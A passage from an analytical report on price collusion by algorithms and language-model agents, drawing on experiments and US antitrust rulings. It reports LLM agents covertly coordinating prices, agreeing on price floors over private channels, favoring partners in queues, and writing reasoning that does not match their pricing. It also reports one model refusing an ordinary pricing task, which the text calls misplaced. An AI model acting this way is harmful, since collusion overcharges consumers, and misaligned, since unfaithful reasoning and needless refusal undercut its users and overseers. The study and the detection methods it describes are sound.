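Each change has to leave the rest of the learning problem the same. When Calvano and colleagues removed their programs' memory, the table shrank from 3,375 entries to 15. The programs could then try every price far more often, so prices might have fallen because the programs made fewer mistakes rather than because they could no longer punish. A fairer test would replace the past prices with a random number from 1 to 225. The table would stay the same size, but the programs would have no record of past prices and so nothing to punish. Changing the programs' patience raises a similar problem, because a lower discount factor also changes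 how quickly new results replace old ones in the table. Calvano and colleagues noticed this when the index rose slightly again among their most short-sighted programs.

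## Do language-model agents coordinate on purpose?

An investigator can only infer a Q-learner's aims from its behavior, because a finished Q-table contains estimated profits but no reasons. An LLM agent usually writes something before it sets a price, and that text can sound like an admission of intent. One pricing agent wrote in its plan, "Avoid drastic price drops to prevent the risk of an unhealthy price war." If a sales manager had written that in a memo, a lawyer would treat it as evidence of the manager's intent. The same sentence from a language model is equally strong evidence only if it influenced the price the model then set.

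### Two agents told to maximize profit

That plan comes from an experiment in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put OpenAI's GPT-4 into the market that Calvano and colleagues had built for Q-learners, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. Two agents set prices for 300 rounds. Before each choice, an agent saw both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds, its own sales and profits, and the plans and insights it had written in the previous round. Its prompt included an instruction to maximize the user's long-run profit, but no mention of collusion or retaliation, no explanation of how customers respond to prices, and no indication that the competitor was a program. The agents could affect each other only through their prices.

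The researchers first checked which models could price competently without a competitor. GPT-4 came close to the best price within 100 rounds in all three trial runs, but the other four models never settled on it. A model that can't find a profitable price alone might also overcharge by mistake when it has a competitor.

Fish and colleagues then ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts that differed in only a few lines. One included a repeated instruction to do nothing that would undermine profitability. The other included encouragement to try risky or aggressive experiments and a reminder that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. With the profit-focused prompt, the sellers' profits came close to a monopolist's, and some sellers charged more than a monopolist would. With the aggressive prompt, prices averaged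 1.69, and the average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.55.

A shop owner might pick either prompt without thinking about competitors. The extra information in the aggressive prompt doesn't explain the difference, because agents with either prompt already knew that undercutting sells more, and confirmed it in 20 out of 20 trials when the researchers asked. A third prompt, based on the aggressive one, told the agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This should make a seller that keeps its price high to protect future profit more tempted to undercut, but the average price hardly moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. The result is only mild evidence against deliberate restraint, since the prompt didn't specify how much less later profits were worth. The agents' plans also mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the new wording drew attention to the future.

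When the researchers repeated the profit-focused version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, prices averaged 1.79 and the index was about 0.43. Wording had a similar effect in auctions where two agents bid for an item worth the same to both, so that competition should push bids up to its full value. The bidders kept an average of 11.5% of the item's value as profit after a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, but 0.6% after a reminder that higher bids win more often.

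### Editing an agent's plans

Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from the agents' plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those expressed a wish to avoid one. About 60% of these came from agents with the profit-focused prompt. Those agents also charged more, but the prompt could have caused both the worry about price wars and the higher prices without the worry affecting the prices.

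To find out, the researchers went back to early rounds of finished runs. They replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights, and had it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, prices averaged 0.039 higher than in the original runs, about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The increase was 0.058 for agents with the aggressive prompt and 0.020 for the other agents, which may already have been inclined to avoid price wars.

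The wording of the plan, rather than the erasure of the insights, must account for the difference in prices between the two tests. The researchers erased the insights in both, but prices fell by 0.038 in the second, where they inserted sentences that recommended undercutting.

This is good evidence that a written plan can change an LLM agent's price. It is weaker evidence about the agents' own motives, because the researchers chose which sentences to insert, and an agent that acts on an inserted sentence might not have written it itself. Sentences about price wars made up less than 0.3% of what the agents wrote in their plans. A more direct test would be to delete an agent's own sentences about retaliation and check whether its price falls.

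The prices give little evidence that the agents punished each other. With the profit-focused prompt, an agent charged about 0.01 less after its rival's price had been 0.10 lower, and the estimates imply that a lasting cut of that size would eventually lower the agent's price by about 0.02. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with a reward-punishment strategy, and it is, but the response is weaker than ordinary competition would produce. In their market, a seller that simply chose its most profitable price given its rival's would respond to a cut of 0.10 with a cut of about 0.04.

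### Coordination by common origin

Agents can also end up with the same price without reacting to each other. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an early test in which 30 agents, all running on the same model, started building a computer game at the same moment. Each had to name its branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents wrote short stories on any subject they liked, and several agents in several runs chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

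The agents in separate runs could not copy one another. They made similar choices because they were the same model with nearly the same instructions. Two students can likewise give the same wrong answer because they learned from the same textbook, and a teacher who suspects cheating has to rule this out.

Suppose shops A and B each ask a copy of the same model for an opening price, and both copies suggest 6. Neither copy has seen the other's price, so neither can be rewarding or punishing the other. This is coordination by common origin, which needs no threat, message or memory.

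In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had inexpensive models from four companies set prices in a market with four sellers, a competitive price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Lee tested each model in markets where all four sellers used it, and also tested several mixtures of models, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. All 220 sellers that used Google's Gemini opened at exactly 3.00, and all 220 that used Anthropic's Claude opened at exactly 2.50.

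In 4 of the 20 markets where all four sellers used Gemini, the price then stayed at 3.00. Customers buy so little at that price that each seller earned less than half of the competitive profit. By Lee's demand formula, a seller that dropped to about 1.79 on its own would have earned roughly 16 times as much. The agents had nevertheless coordinated on 3.00, and they described it as a stable cooperative equilibrium that nobody had a reason to leave.

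Sharing an origin doesn't always make agents more likely to cooperate, either. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates. The agents all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time.

In most of Lee's markets, sellers lowered their prices from the opening level during the first 30 rounds. In those rounds, when a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude seller, that seller cut its own price in the next round about half the time. After that, a new undercut led to a price cut in the next round only 22% of the time for Gemini and 18% for Claude. Prices stayed high anyway, with a collusion index of 0.72 in all-Gemini markets and 0.79 in all-Claude markets.

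A seller could raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by dropping its price to 1.50 while the other three held the monopoly price. Passing up such a large gain when rivals seldom retaliate looks more like habit than collusion. Still, a one-in-five chance of immediate retaliation might deter a cautious seller, and Lee's agents may have remembered the early rounds, when retaliation was more common.

The mixed markets suggest the same thing. When two Gemini sellers competed with two DeepSeek sellers, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79. Gemini's high starting price helped keep prices up across the market, but the DeepSeek sellers captured 87% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit, while the Gemini sellers captured 59%. Keppo and colleagues likewise saw a larger model set the price while a smaller one followed. The Gemini sellers mostly let their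 rivals stay six cents below them and take their customers, although one would expect them to act against those rivals if they had been trying to hold them to a high price.

### Agents that can talk

Agents' purpose is much harder to doubt when they discuss it. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When they had a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent warned the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. Such an offer makes sense only if it is meant to change what the other sellers do.

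Without a channel, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but identical prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreed minimum. Competing sellers with identical costs may also charge the same price, and copies of one model may tend to pick the same number.

*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested 13 models in auction games with three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds. The agents could send private messages, but their instructions suggested no use for them and allowed silence. Sellers proposed minimum prices and asked rivals to agree. Some took turns winning rounds. For example, a GPT-4o seller proposed "you set 71, I set 70" so that it would win the current round and its partner the next. Another language model, OpenAI's o3, read the logs and scored them for illegality.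 The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4.

These percentages are less reliable than the messages themselves. The judge was also one of the models under test, and it scored the logs for anticompetitive conduct instead of measuring how far prices exceeded a competitive level. It gave some very high scores to deals between a buyer and a seller, such as an offer to ask 70 if the buyer would bid 70. Such a deal may undermine a sealed-bid auction, but most sales involve a buyer and a seller agreeing on a price. The instructions also described each agent as purely an "execution algorithm" and assigned risk checks to another system, which may have encouraged the models to leave legal questions to someone else. Even with these limitations, the sellers that asked their competitors not to undercut them were plainly trying to raise the price.

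Agents can also favor one another without an explicit agreement. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 15 kinds of simulation for *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (listed by ICML as *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*). Sellers with no explicit way to coordinate drifted toward high prices. When agents competed for cheap computing time, pairs sometimes moved each other up the queue and delayed everyone else.

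Huang and colleagues attribute both results to agents that adapt strategically to their incentives. A shared habit could also produce the sellers' pattern, as Lee's opening prices show. The queue is stronger evidence of strategy, because an agent there helps one partner and delays the rest, and copies that merely made the same choices would have no reason to single anyone out.

### How much written reasons are worth

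Lee counted how often the agents' notes contained words such as "collude" or "collusion". The index and price in the table come from markets where all four sellers used the same model. The last column covers every market that included the model.

| Model | Collusion index | Average price | Share of notes that mention collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 21% |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 23% |
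| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 34% |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0.1% |

GPT's index is negative because its sellers usually charged far more than a monopolist would and lost most of their customers. They almost never wrote about collusion or cooperation. DeepSeek's agents wrote about collusion the most and charged the least, so an investigator who searched the notes for talk of collusion would flag the sellers with the lowest prices first. In half of the all-DeepSeek markets, the price settled near the competitive level after a series of one-cent cuts, and the agents still described the result as tacit collusion.

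For nine models, Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, compared what agents wrote with what they did. They recorded the causes and effects each agent mentioned in its reasoning and looked for the same links in the record of prices, sales and profits. They also checked whether agents that used cooperative language priced cooperatively. With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest collusion index, 0.98, and its cooperative language matched its pricing. GPT-5's reasoning best matched the statistical links, and its index was 0.56. Mistral 7B kept prices slightly above the competitive level, with an index of 0.18, and never used cooperative language. Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning is not enough to detect collusion.

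The conclusion is sound, although the researchers' measures are rough. They counted a price as cooperative only if it was higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers that both stayed at 6 would count as neutral. In one run with three sellers, the Sonnet 4.5 agents' reasoning referred to all of their rivals' prices, but the statistics showed only one of the six possible influences of one seller on another. The agents may have written about rivals without responding to them, or prices may have moved too little to reveal a response. If an agent never sees a price cut, this kind of data can't show whether it would have punished one.

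Agents may also coordinate without writing anything about it, as in nearly all the collusive episodes that Rose and colleagues found in one environment. This doesn't show that the agents lacked a purpose, since gas station owners also rarely write down why they matched a competitor's price.

An agent's general assurances are even less reliable than its notes. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a merchant to collude with other sellers, it said it wouldn't. Two merchants could each receive this reassurance, use the model in good faith and still end up charging far more than the competitive price.

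An agent's written reasons are most useful when they make a prediction that someone can check. "Maintain stability" is consistent with almost any price, but if agent A writes that it will stay at 6 unless agent B goes below 5.80, a tester can lower B's price to 5.90 and then to 5.70 and see whether A moves only after the second cut.

### Whether it matters that a model has read about cartels

Unlike a Q-learner, a language model is trained on text about price wars before it sets any prices. Nobody can yet trace an LLM agent's avoidance of price wars to particular training documents, but Fish and colleagues consider it plausible that published antitrust cases and research papers influence such behavior. If so, each well-documented cartel prosecution might make future pricing agents slightly better at coordinating.

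Under current US law, this knowledge makes little difference if the agents never communicate. An economist who owns a gas station can lawfully match a competitor's posted price, just as any other owner can, despite knowing how cartels work. *Gypsum* treats knowledge of the probable effect on prices as enough for criminal intent, but in that case the knowledge belonged to people whom a court could convict. The model's knowledge matters more under a foreseeability test, because a deployer should expect that a system able to explain how sellers avoid price wars might avoid one itself.

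Sending messages matters more to the legal question than reading does. Harrington argued that two pricing programs can't have a mutual understanding unless each attributes thoughts to the other. A Q-learner records its rival only as a price. A language-model seller that asks two competitors to keep their prices above 60, waits for their replies and adjusts its own price in response is at least treating them as parties that can accept or refuse. Courts often have to infer what people understood from the same sort of conduct, though philosophers may still doubt that the seller understands anything.

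Knowledge tends to make a wrong morally worse because the person could have used it to hold back. So it matters whether a model's knowledge can restrain it. In the trial runs without a competitor, Anthropic's Claude 2.1 abandoned two runs out of three, and in one refusal it said it was not comfortable recommending strategies that might manipulate prices. The objection was misplaced, since setting a price for a single seller is a normal business task. But a Q-learner could not have had that objection, nor could it respond to an instruction not to collude. Keppo and colleagues found that LLM agents do respond to such an instruction.

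This gives developers a responsibility that the maker of a Q-learner doesn't have. They can train a model to recognize when its pricing harms customers and to act on that. Blaming the model as one would blame an executive is harder to justify. We usually blame people for aims they would endorse, but a few innocent-looking words in the prompt changed how hard these agents competed.

### Evidence that would establish purpose

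The formal test of intention is whether A would act differently if B's high price were guaranteed. These agents learn about their rivals from a record of past prices, so a tester can change that record instead of telling the language model that the price is guaranteed. Telling it may affect it in other ways.

Suppose A and B have both been charging 6. The tester makes two copies of A and gives one a record in which A cut its price several times and B stayed at 6 each time. The other copy gets a record in which B responded to every cut with a cut of its own. If the first copy now charges 4.5 and the second charges 6, then A was holding back because of how B would respond. The tester should repeat this many times, since a language model can give different answers to the same prompt, and should also make irrelevant changes to the record to see how much those alone move the price.

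| What the tester changes | If A is trying to keep B's price up | If A and B share a habit |
|---|---|---|
| The record shows that B never answers price cuts | A undercuts B | A stays near 6 |
| A's own sentences about retaliation disappear from its plans | A's price probably falls | A's price stays the same |
| All costs and prices are 3.2 times larger | A's price rises 3.2 times | A may choose a different round number |

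An agent that keeps its price at 6 against an unresponsive rival may be acting out of habit, or it may plan too poorly to notice that 4.5 earns more. The tester should therefore first check that the agent can find the best price when it has no rival. The second change can also fail to reveal a real purpose, because the agent may work out the danger of retaliation again from the price record.

When agents send messages, the tester can change the replies. Suppose A proposes a price of 6, B accepts, and A then doesn't undercut B even though it would profit from doing so. The tester can replay the round with B refusing. If A now undercuts, it was relying on the agreement. Nakamura and colleagues found that agents don't always do what they propose, so it matters to check their behavior.

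The model's internal activity may eventually provide independent evidence. Rose and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read this activity, on agents instructed to collude. On every model they tested, their best method detected collusion almost perfectly in a new task, a card game in which the colluders signaled through their public play. The probes worked only partly on agents that colluded without instructions. They may have learned to recognize obedience to an instruction as well as collusion, so a positive reading should only supplement the behavioral tests.

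Clear evidence that an agent coordinates on purpose does not necessarily show where the purpose came from. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process rewrote pricing agents' instructions over three rounds. The first revision had the agents track their competitors' lowest and median prices. Later revisions told them to keep a stable discount relative to other sellers and avoid ties. These rules make it easier for prices to move in parallel. An agent that follows them is carrying out a plan to coordinate, although no person wrote the plan and the agent didn't think of it while setting prices. To find the source of the plan, an investigator would need every earlier version of the prompt and the process's optimization target.

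## How much human choice makes an agreement?

No court has yet ruled on pricing agents that learned to coordinate entirely on their own. The closest cases concern people who hand much of their pricing to software that their competitors also use. Hotel guests in Las Vegas and Atlantic City sued over products from the same vendor, Cendyn, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results within a year. In both cities, most of what the hotel managers did was ordinary business. They subscribed to the software, gave it data and usually accepted the room rates it recommended.

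### Las Vegas

The Las Vegas hotels adopted the software over about ten years, beginning with Caesars in 2004. The vendor advertised that clients accepted 90% of its recommendations. The guests alleged a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which the hotels had agreed with one another to use the software and follow its recommendations. They also claimed that the vendor's separate licenses with each hotel had together raised prices. The trial judge dismissed both claims, and the guests gave up their appeal on the conspiracy claim.

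In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* (Bea, 2025), the Ninth Circuit therefore had to decide only whether the licenses broke the law, and it upheld the dismissal. The licenses were agreements, but they only obliged the hotels to pay and the vendor to supply software. They did not require the hotels to charge particular prices or stop them from using other software, so they did not restrain competition for hotel rooms.

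Bea compared the vendor to a market research firm. If several hotels learn from the same firm that guests like to sleep late, they may all start charging extra for a late checkout, but each still has an incentive to undercut the others. The comparison fits a vendor that supplies research better than one that recommends prices. A hotel that reads a report on guests' habits still has to work out its own rates, whereas the vendor in Harrington's model recommends the prices that maximize its clients' joint profit. But the Las Vegas guests had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to price another's rooms.

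The ruling is narrower than its result suggests. Bea wrote that the hotels would "undoubtedly" have broken the law if they had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations, even non-binding ones. In 1960 the same court had upheld the conviction of a car dealers' association over a price list that no dealer had to follow, because the dealers had agreed to use it as a starting point. Bea also left open whether a firm restrains trade by giving a third party binding power over its prices. That question matters for agents that set prices without anyone approving the prices, since their deployers delegate more than these hotels did.

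On April 20, 2026, the Supreme Court declined the guests' request to review the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). The refusal leaves the ruling in place without endorsing it.

### Atlantic City

On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit revived the Atlantic City guests' conspiracy claim in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) calls the ruling the first in which a federal appeals court let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing survive a motion to dismiss, a request to end a case before the parties gather evidence. Judges deciding such a motion assume the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

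The guests allege that each hotel gave the vendor a continuous feed of its private prices and occupancy. The software combined this with the same data from competing hotels and sent recommended rates straight to the hotels' booking systems several times a day. Staff needed special permission to change a rate, and the vendor scored each hotel on how often its staff did so. The hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

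Room rates then went up while the hotels grew emptier. Between 2017 and 2019, the hotels' combined occupancy fell by 8% and their room revenue rose by about 22%. In 2022 they rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. Growing demand alone wouldn't explain this, since it should fill rooms as well as raise rates. Rising costs could explain part of it, because US consumer prices rose by roughly 14% between 2019 and 2022. The Hard Rock also opened in 2018, which complicates the combined figures because a new hotel adds revenue and takes guests from the others. But the extra rooms should have pushed rates down.

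Because parallel prices aren't enough, the court looked for plus factors. The guests said the hotels had a motive to conspire after years of weak finances following the 2008 recession, and that keeping rates high went against each hotel's own interest. The Third Circuit usually gives these two factors little weight in a market with few sellers, where prices can stay high without an agreement. It made an exception for casinos because a casino-hotel with empty rooms loses gamblers as well as room revenue, which gives it an unusually strong reason to cut rates. Unless the hotels expected one another to hold back, the court wrote, "we can think of no other explanation" for the high rates.

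That seems too confident. A footnote in the opinion cites state reports in which casino revenue fell from about 72% of the industry's total to about 55% between 2017 and 2019, while the share from rooms rose from 11% to about 19%. Higher room rates would have produced some of that shift, but hotels that were earning less from gambling also had less reason to sell rooms cheaply. The defendants can still make this argument when the parties have evidence to test it.

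The remaining plus factors concern contact among the hotels. The guests allege that the hotels exchanged private data through the software, had opportunities to conspire at industry events and abruptly stopped pricing independently. A vendor executive had publicly urged hotels to avoid "the infamous 'race to the bottom,'" and the vendor had led discussions with hotel managers about avoiding price wars.

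The guests come closest to describing a meeting of minds when they allege that the managers of each hotel understood that their recommended rates drew on competitors' private data, and that those competitors knew this too. This is an allegation about what people understood, so the guests don't have to show that the software understood anything.

The trial judge had rejected the claim partly because the hotels signed up for the software at different times over fourteen years. The Third Circuit answered that the guests had alleged a conspiracy in how the hotels used the software from 2018 onward, not in how they came to buy it. The trial judge also wanted more detail about how the software handled data, but the appeals court thought no outsider could supply that before seeing the software. The hotels' ability to override the rates didn't defeat the claim either, because conspirators who agree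 on a price have fixed it even if they sometimes depart from it.

The opinion also quotes Ohlhausen's 2017 remarks about "a guy named Bob." Ohlhausen said that if Bob isn't allowed to collect confidential pricing plans from every seller in a market and then tell them all what to charge, an algorithm probably isn't either. The court applied that reasoning to the software the guests describe.

The court did not decide whether the hotels fixed prices. It expressly made no finding about how the software works, and it warned that the guests will face a higher burden at the next stage. It also did not decide whether using the software at the same time would count as parallel conduct without the matching movements in price and occupancy. The hotels could be liable whether the vendor was the hub of a conspiracy or merely a channel that made one easier, so the court did not say which it was.

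### How far the rulings conflict

Lawyers disagree about whether the two courts applied different law. Alston & Bird (2026) call the result a split over "a nearly identical case." *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (Goerlich, Powell and colleagues, 2026) says only that it may create a conflict. Morgan Lewis' *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) emphasizes that the Las Vegas guests had dropped their conspiracy claim and not alleged an exchange of confidential prices.

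| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement at issue on appeal | Each hotel's license with the vendor | An agreement among the hotels |
| Competitors' private data | No allegation that the vendor shared or pooled it | Allegedly used to recommend each hotel's rates |
| Recommendations accepted | 90%, according to the vendor's marketing | 90% |
| Power to override | Yes, with permission | Yes, with permission, and the vendor kept score |
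| Result | Case over | Case continues |

The cases differ enough in the first two rows that the rulings could both be correct. Both courts would condemn an agreement among hotels to follow a vendor's prices, but not the mere purchase of the same product. Bea noted that the analysis might change if the vendor had shared confidential data among its clients. The direct conflict is between the Third Circuit and the trial judge in Las Vegas. The Atlantic City trial judge had largely followed the Las Vegas judge's reasons for dismissing the conspiracy claim, and the Ninth Circuit never reviewed those reasons.

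The two appeals courts seem to draw different conclusions from similar behavior. Bea thought hotels might accept most recommendations because they trust them or want to save effort, while the Third Circuit treated the same 90% acceptance rate as support for an agreement. When the Las Vegas guests complained that hotels had stopped trying to fill their rooms and started maximizing profit, Bea replied that firms normally maximize profit. The Third Circuit counted a similar change in Atlantic City as evidence against the hotels. A future case with a conspiracy claim but no shared private data would show whether this difference matters. Morrison Foerster's *(Still) All About Algorithms* identifies the question in such a case as whether it's enough that each user of a program knew others were using it too.

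### Choosing to contribute and rely

In 2026 the US Justice Department took the position that intent lies in the human decision to contribute to a system and rely on it. On this view, a hotel manager acts with intent by connecting the hotel's data to the system and letting the resulting rates go out, even though no person chose a particular price.

The department's position fits the Atlantic City allegations well, but it leaves a gap that the *Gypsum* footnote helps identify. A manager who contributes data and relies on the output plainly intends to use the system, and may also intend to raise prices. To intend an *agreement*, the manager must also expect competitors to do the same and count on it. In Atlantic City, the allegation of mutual knowledge fills this gap. Without something like it, the department's position would treat a purchase as a conspiracy, which both appeals courts refused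 to do. The position also doesn't bind judges, because it is an enforcer's view.

The department had sued RealPage over software that recommends rents to landlords. Mondaq's *From the Strip to SCOTUS* summarizes the allegation as price coordination in rental housing. In a settlement that the department proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to several limits:

- The software may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent.
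- RealPage may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old, and may not model local effects for any area smaller than a state.
- It must remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned the rents of competing landlords.
- It must stop surveying landlords for sensitive information and stop discussing trends based on private data at meetings about the software.

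RealPage also accepted a court-appointed monitor and promised to help the government in its case against landlords, but did not admit wrongdoing. The settlement's terms apply whether or not anyone intended to coordinate, which makes them easier to enforce than a ban on conspiracy. The rule about aligning features also answers part of Harrington's objection that a vendor can coordinate its clients without sharing their data. But the settlement binds only RealPage and sets no precedent about what counts as an agreement. Private lawsuits over the software continue. According to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*, a federal judge in Tennessee refused to let state attorneys general join settlement talks there but agreed to consider their objections to the terms.

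California went further by changing its antitrust statute. Its AB 325, in force since January 2026, covers a "common pricing algorithm," meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, even public data, to influence a price. The law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also bans using or distributing one while coercing someone else to adopt its recommended price, even without a conspiracy. The law doesn't define coercion, so a vendor that penalizes clients for overriding its prices may be taking a risk.

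AB 325 also makes it easier to start a lawsuit under California's antitrust statute, even if the case doesn't involve software. Plaintiffs must allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but no longer need facts that tend to rule out independent action. This helps plaintiffs whose evidence fits both a secret deal and separate decisions, as it usually does in pricing cases. The change doesn't remove the need for a conspiracy, and federal courts generally apply their own pleading rules even to state claims.

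Suppose shops A and B each ask the same language model what to charge, and each tells it the other's current price. The model is arguably a common pricing algorithm, since both shops use it and it draws on competitor data. If the shops never made an agreement and nobody pressured them, neither ban applies, even if both end up charging 6. New York's law on rent software also covers reckless disregard, but it applies only to residential rents.

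### When only one firm has acted

The FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition" and doesn't mention agreements, so it might cover a firm that raises prices without agreeing to do so with anyone. The main limit on this use of the Act is the *Ethyl* decision of 1984, which concerned lead additives for gasoline. Du Pont and Ethyl together had about 72% of the market. They quoted prices that included delivery, gave customers extra notice of price increases and promised that no customer would pay more than another. The FTC argued that these practices made prices easier to predict and so helped a few sellers keep them high. It did not claim that the companies had agreed to use the practices.

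A federal appeals court set the FTC's order aside. It held that without an agreement, the FTC must show at least some sign of oppressive conduct, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of an independent, legitimate business reason. The history of the practices greatly weakened the FTC's case. Ethyl had begun all of them before 1948, while it was still the only producer and so had no competitor to coordinate with. Customers wanted delivered prices, and small refiners wanted assurance that large ones weren't getting a discount.

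Project Nessie, Amazon's alleged program for finding price increases that other stores would follow, is a better case for the FTC because that purpose depends on competitors. BCLP's *The FTC and State Case Against Amazon Highlights Risks and Impacts* adds that Amazon allegedly turned the program off when the media paid more attention to its prices, which would suggest that people at the company knew how it would look. Amazon says the program was meant to keep price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it dropped the program because it didn't work as intended.

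Amazon (2024) argued that no court had ever been the first to rule that conduct lawful under the Sherman Act was an unfair method of competition, and that the FTC's own administrative judges had to hear such a claim first. The trial judge, John Chun, let the Nessie claim proceed anyway. Law360 reported that the court confirmed in April 2025 that the FTC could sue directly in federal court, a month after New Jersey and Pennsylvania lost their state-law claims over Nessie. ITIF's *Much Ado About Nothing* (2024) contends that Chun misapplied *Ethyl*, and calls it odd to accuse a monopolist of needing its rivals' cooperation. But the FTC pleaded Nessie as a standalone claim that doesn't depend on Amazon having a monopoly, so the oddity isn't a legal obstacle.

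No court has yet found that Nessie was illegal. A scheduling order sets the trial for March 29, 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027* (2025).

A self-learning program would be harder to condemn under *Ethyl*. Suppose it saves each shop 1 per round in staff time and also raises the price to 6, which adds 4 to each shop's profit. Saving staff time is a legitimate reason to use the program, independent of what competitors do, but four fifths of the benefit comes from coordination. *Ethyl* doesn't specify how large the legitimate reason has to be. A manager who bought the program to save time would probably be safe at first, but less so after learning where most of the profit came from, especially if another program could save the same time without raising prices.

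### Agents with nothing in common

Harrington's two booksellers have separate programs and no shared vendor or data. The table shows how little of the Atlantic City case remains.

| Allegation in Atlantic City | The two booksellers |
|---|---|
| Each firm sends private data to the same vendor | Neither does |
| Managers know that competitors rely on the same system | Neither manager knows of the other's program |
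| The vendor urges clients to avoid price wars | A developer promises only profitable pricing |
| Firms nearly always accept the software's price | They always do |
| Firms pass up business that a price cut would win | They do, but an expected reply to the cut could explain it |

The last two rows can't establish an agreement by themselves. A firm that always accepts its own program's price has delegated a decision, but not to a party its competitor also uses. The Third Circuit's special reason for expecting price cuts was that hotel guests gamble, and a bookshop has no equivalent.

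More knowledge would not necessarily change the result. Both managers could read a report explaining that their programs punish price cuts, know that the other has read it, and keep the programs running. This would resemble the mutual knowledge alleged in Atlantic City, but it would also describe gas station owners who understand why none of them cuts prices. The Justice Department's position doesn't help establish an agreement either, because the managers have no common system to contribute to. A prosecutor could say that the market is the common system and that posting a public price contributes to it, but then every gas station with a price sign would be contributing too.

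Coordination among agents is closer to an agreement if the agents can talk. Suppose two language-model agents promise each other to charge 6, as agents did in Anthropic's pricing game, and their owners know nothing about it. This looks like an ordinary agreement except that AI agents made it. US law already holds companies responsible for some agreements that their managers forbade. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a hotel in Portland, Oregon, joined in threatening a boycott of suppliers despite instructions not to, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction.

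Contract law has gone further. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a binding contract even if no person was aware of the terms. A court could reason that if software can commit a firm to a purchase, it can also commit the firm to a price-fixing scheme. The analogy isn't conclusive, because contract law enforces such deals to make automated trade reliable, whereas the Sherman Act requires a "conscious commitment" and violations can lead to prison. It's more persuasive in a civil case for damages than in a criminal one. It doesn't apply to agents that only watch each other's prices, because they haven't exchanged any promises that a court could attribute to their owners.

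Courts would therefore need to make two different rulings. For agents that talk, an appeals court would have to decide whether their promises count as the firm's own when no employee knew of them. For silent agents, a court would have to hold either that a firm commits itself to the other seller by continuing to use a program it knows is coordinating, or that doing so is an unfair method of competition under the FTC Act. The first holding would be hard to reconcile with *Twombly*. The Amazon trial may clarify the FTC's powers, but people allegedly designed Nessie to raise prices so that other sellers would follow, so a ruling against Amazon wouldn't necessarily apply to a program that discovered the tactic itself.

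A legislature could settle the question for silent agents more directly, but it would have to drop the agreement requirement, cover programs that competitors don't share, and say what a firm must not do. It could, for example, ban the reward-punishment strategies that Harrington describes or adopt Schwartz's duty of care. AB 325 does none of these things for two sellers with separate programs.

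## Can deployers predict and prevent it?

A duty of care like Schwartz's is fair only if a careful firm could have foreseen that its pricing software might raise prices and acted to prevent it at a reasonable cost. Studies of gas stations, online shops and apartment buildings give some idea of whether such software raises prices in practice, but most of the evidence on predicting and preventing coordination comes from simulations.

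### Evidence from real markets

Pricing software became widely available to German gas stations in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station priced. In an early version of the study, about 30% of stations showed such changes in several pricing measures within four weeks, mostly in mid-2017. A station might adopt software because its local market is already changing, so the researchers also used the adoption decisions of each brand's headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

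Adoption raised margins only at stations with a local competitor. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. In a 2020 version of the paper, Assad and colleagues estimated a 28% increase in two-station markets where both stations adopted, and found no change where only one did. The 28% applies to the margin, not the pump price, so on a margin of 10 cents a liter it would add less than 3 cents.

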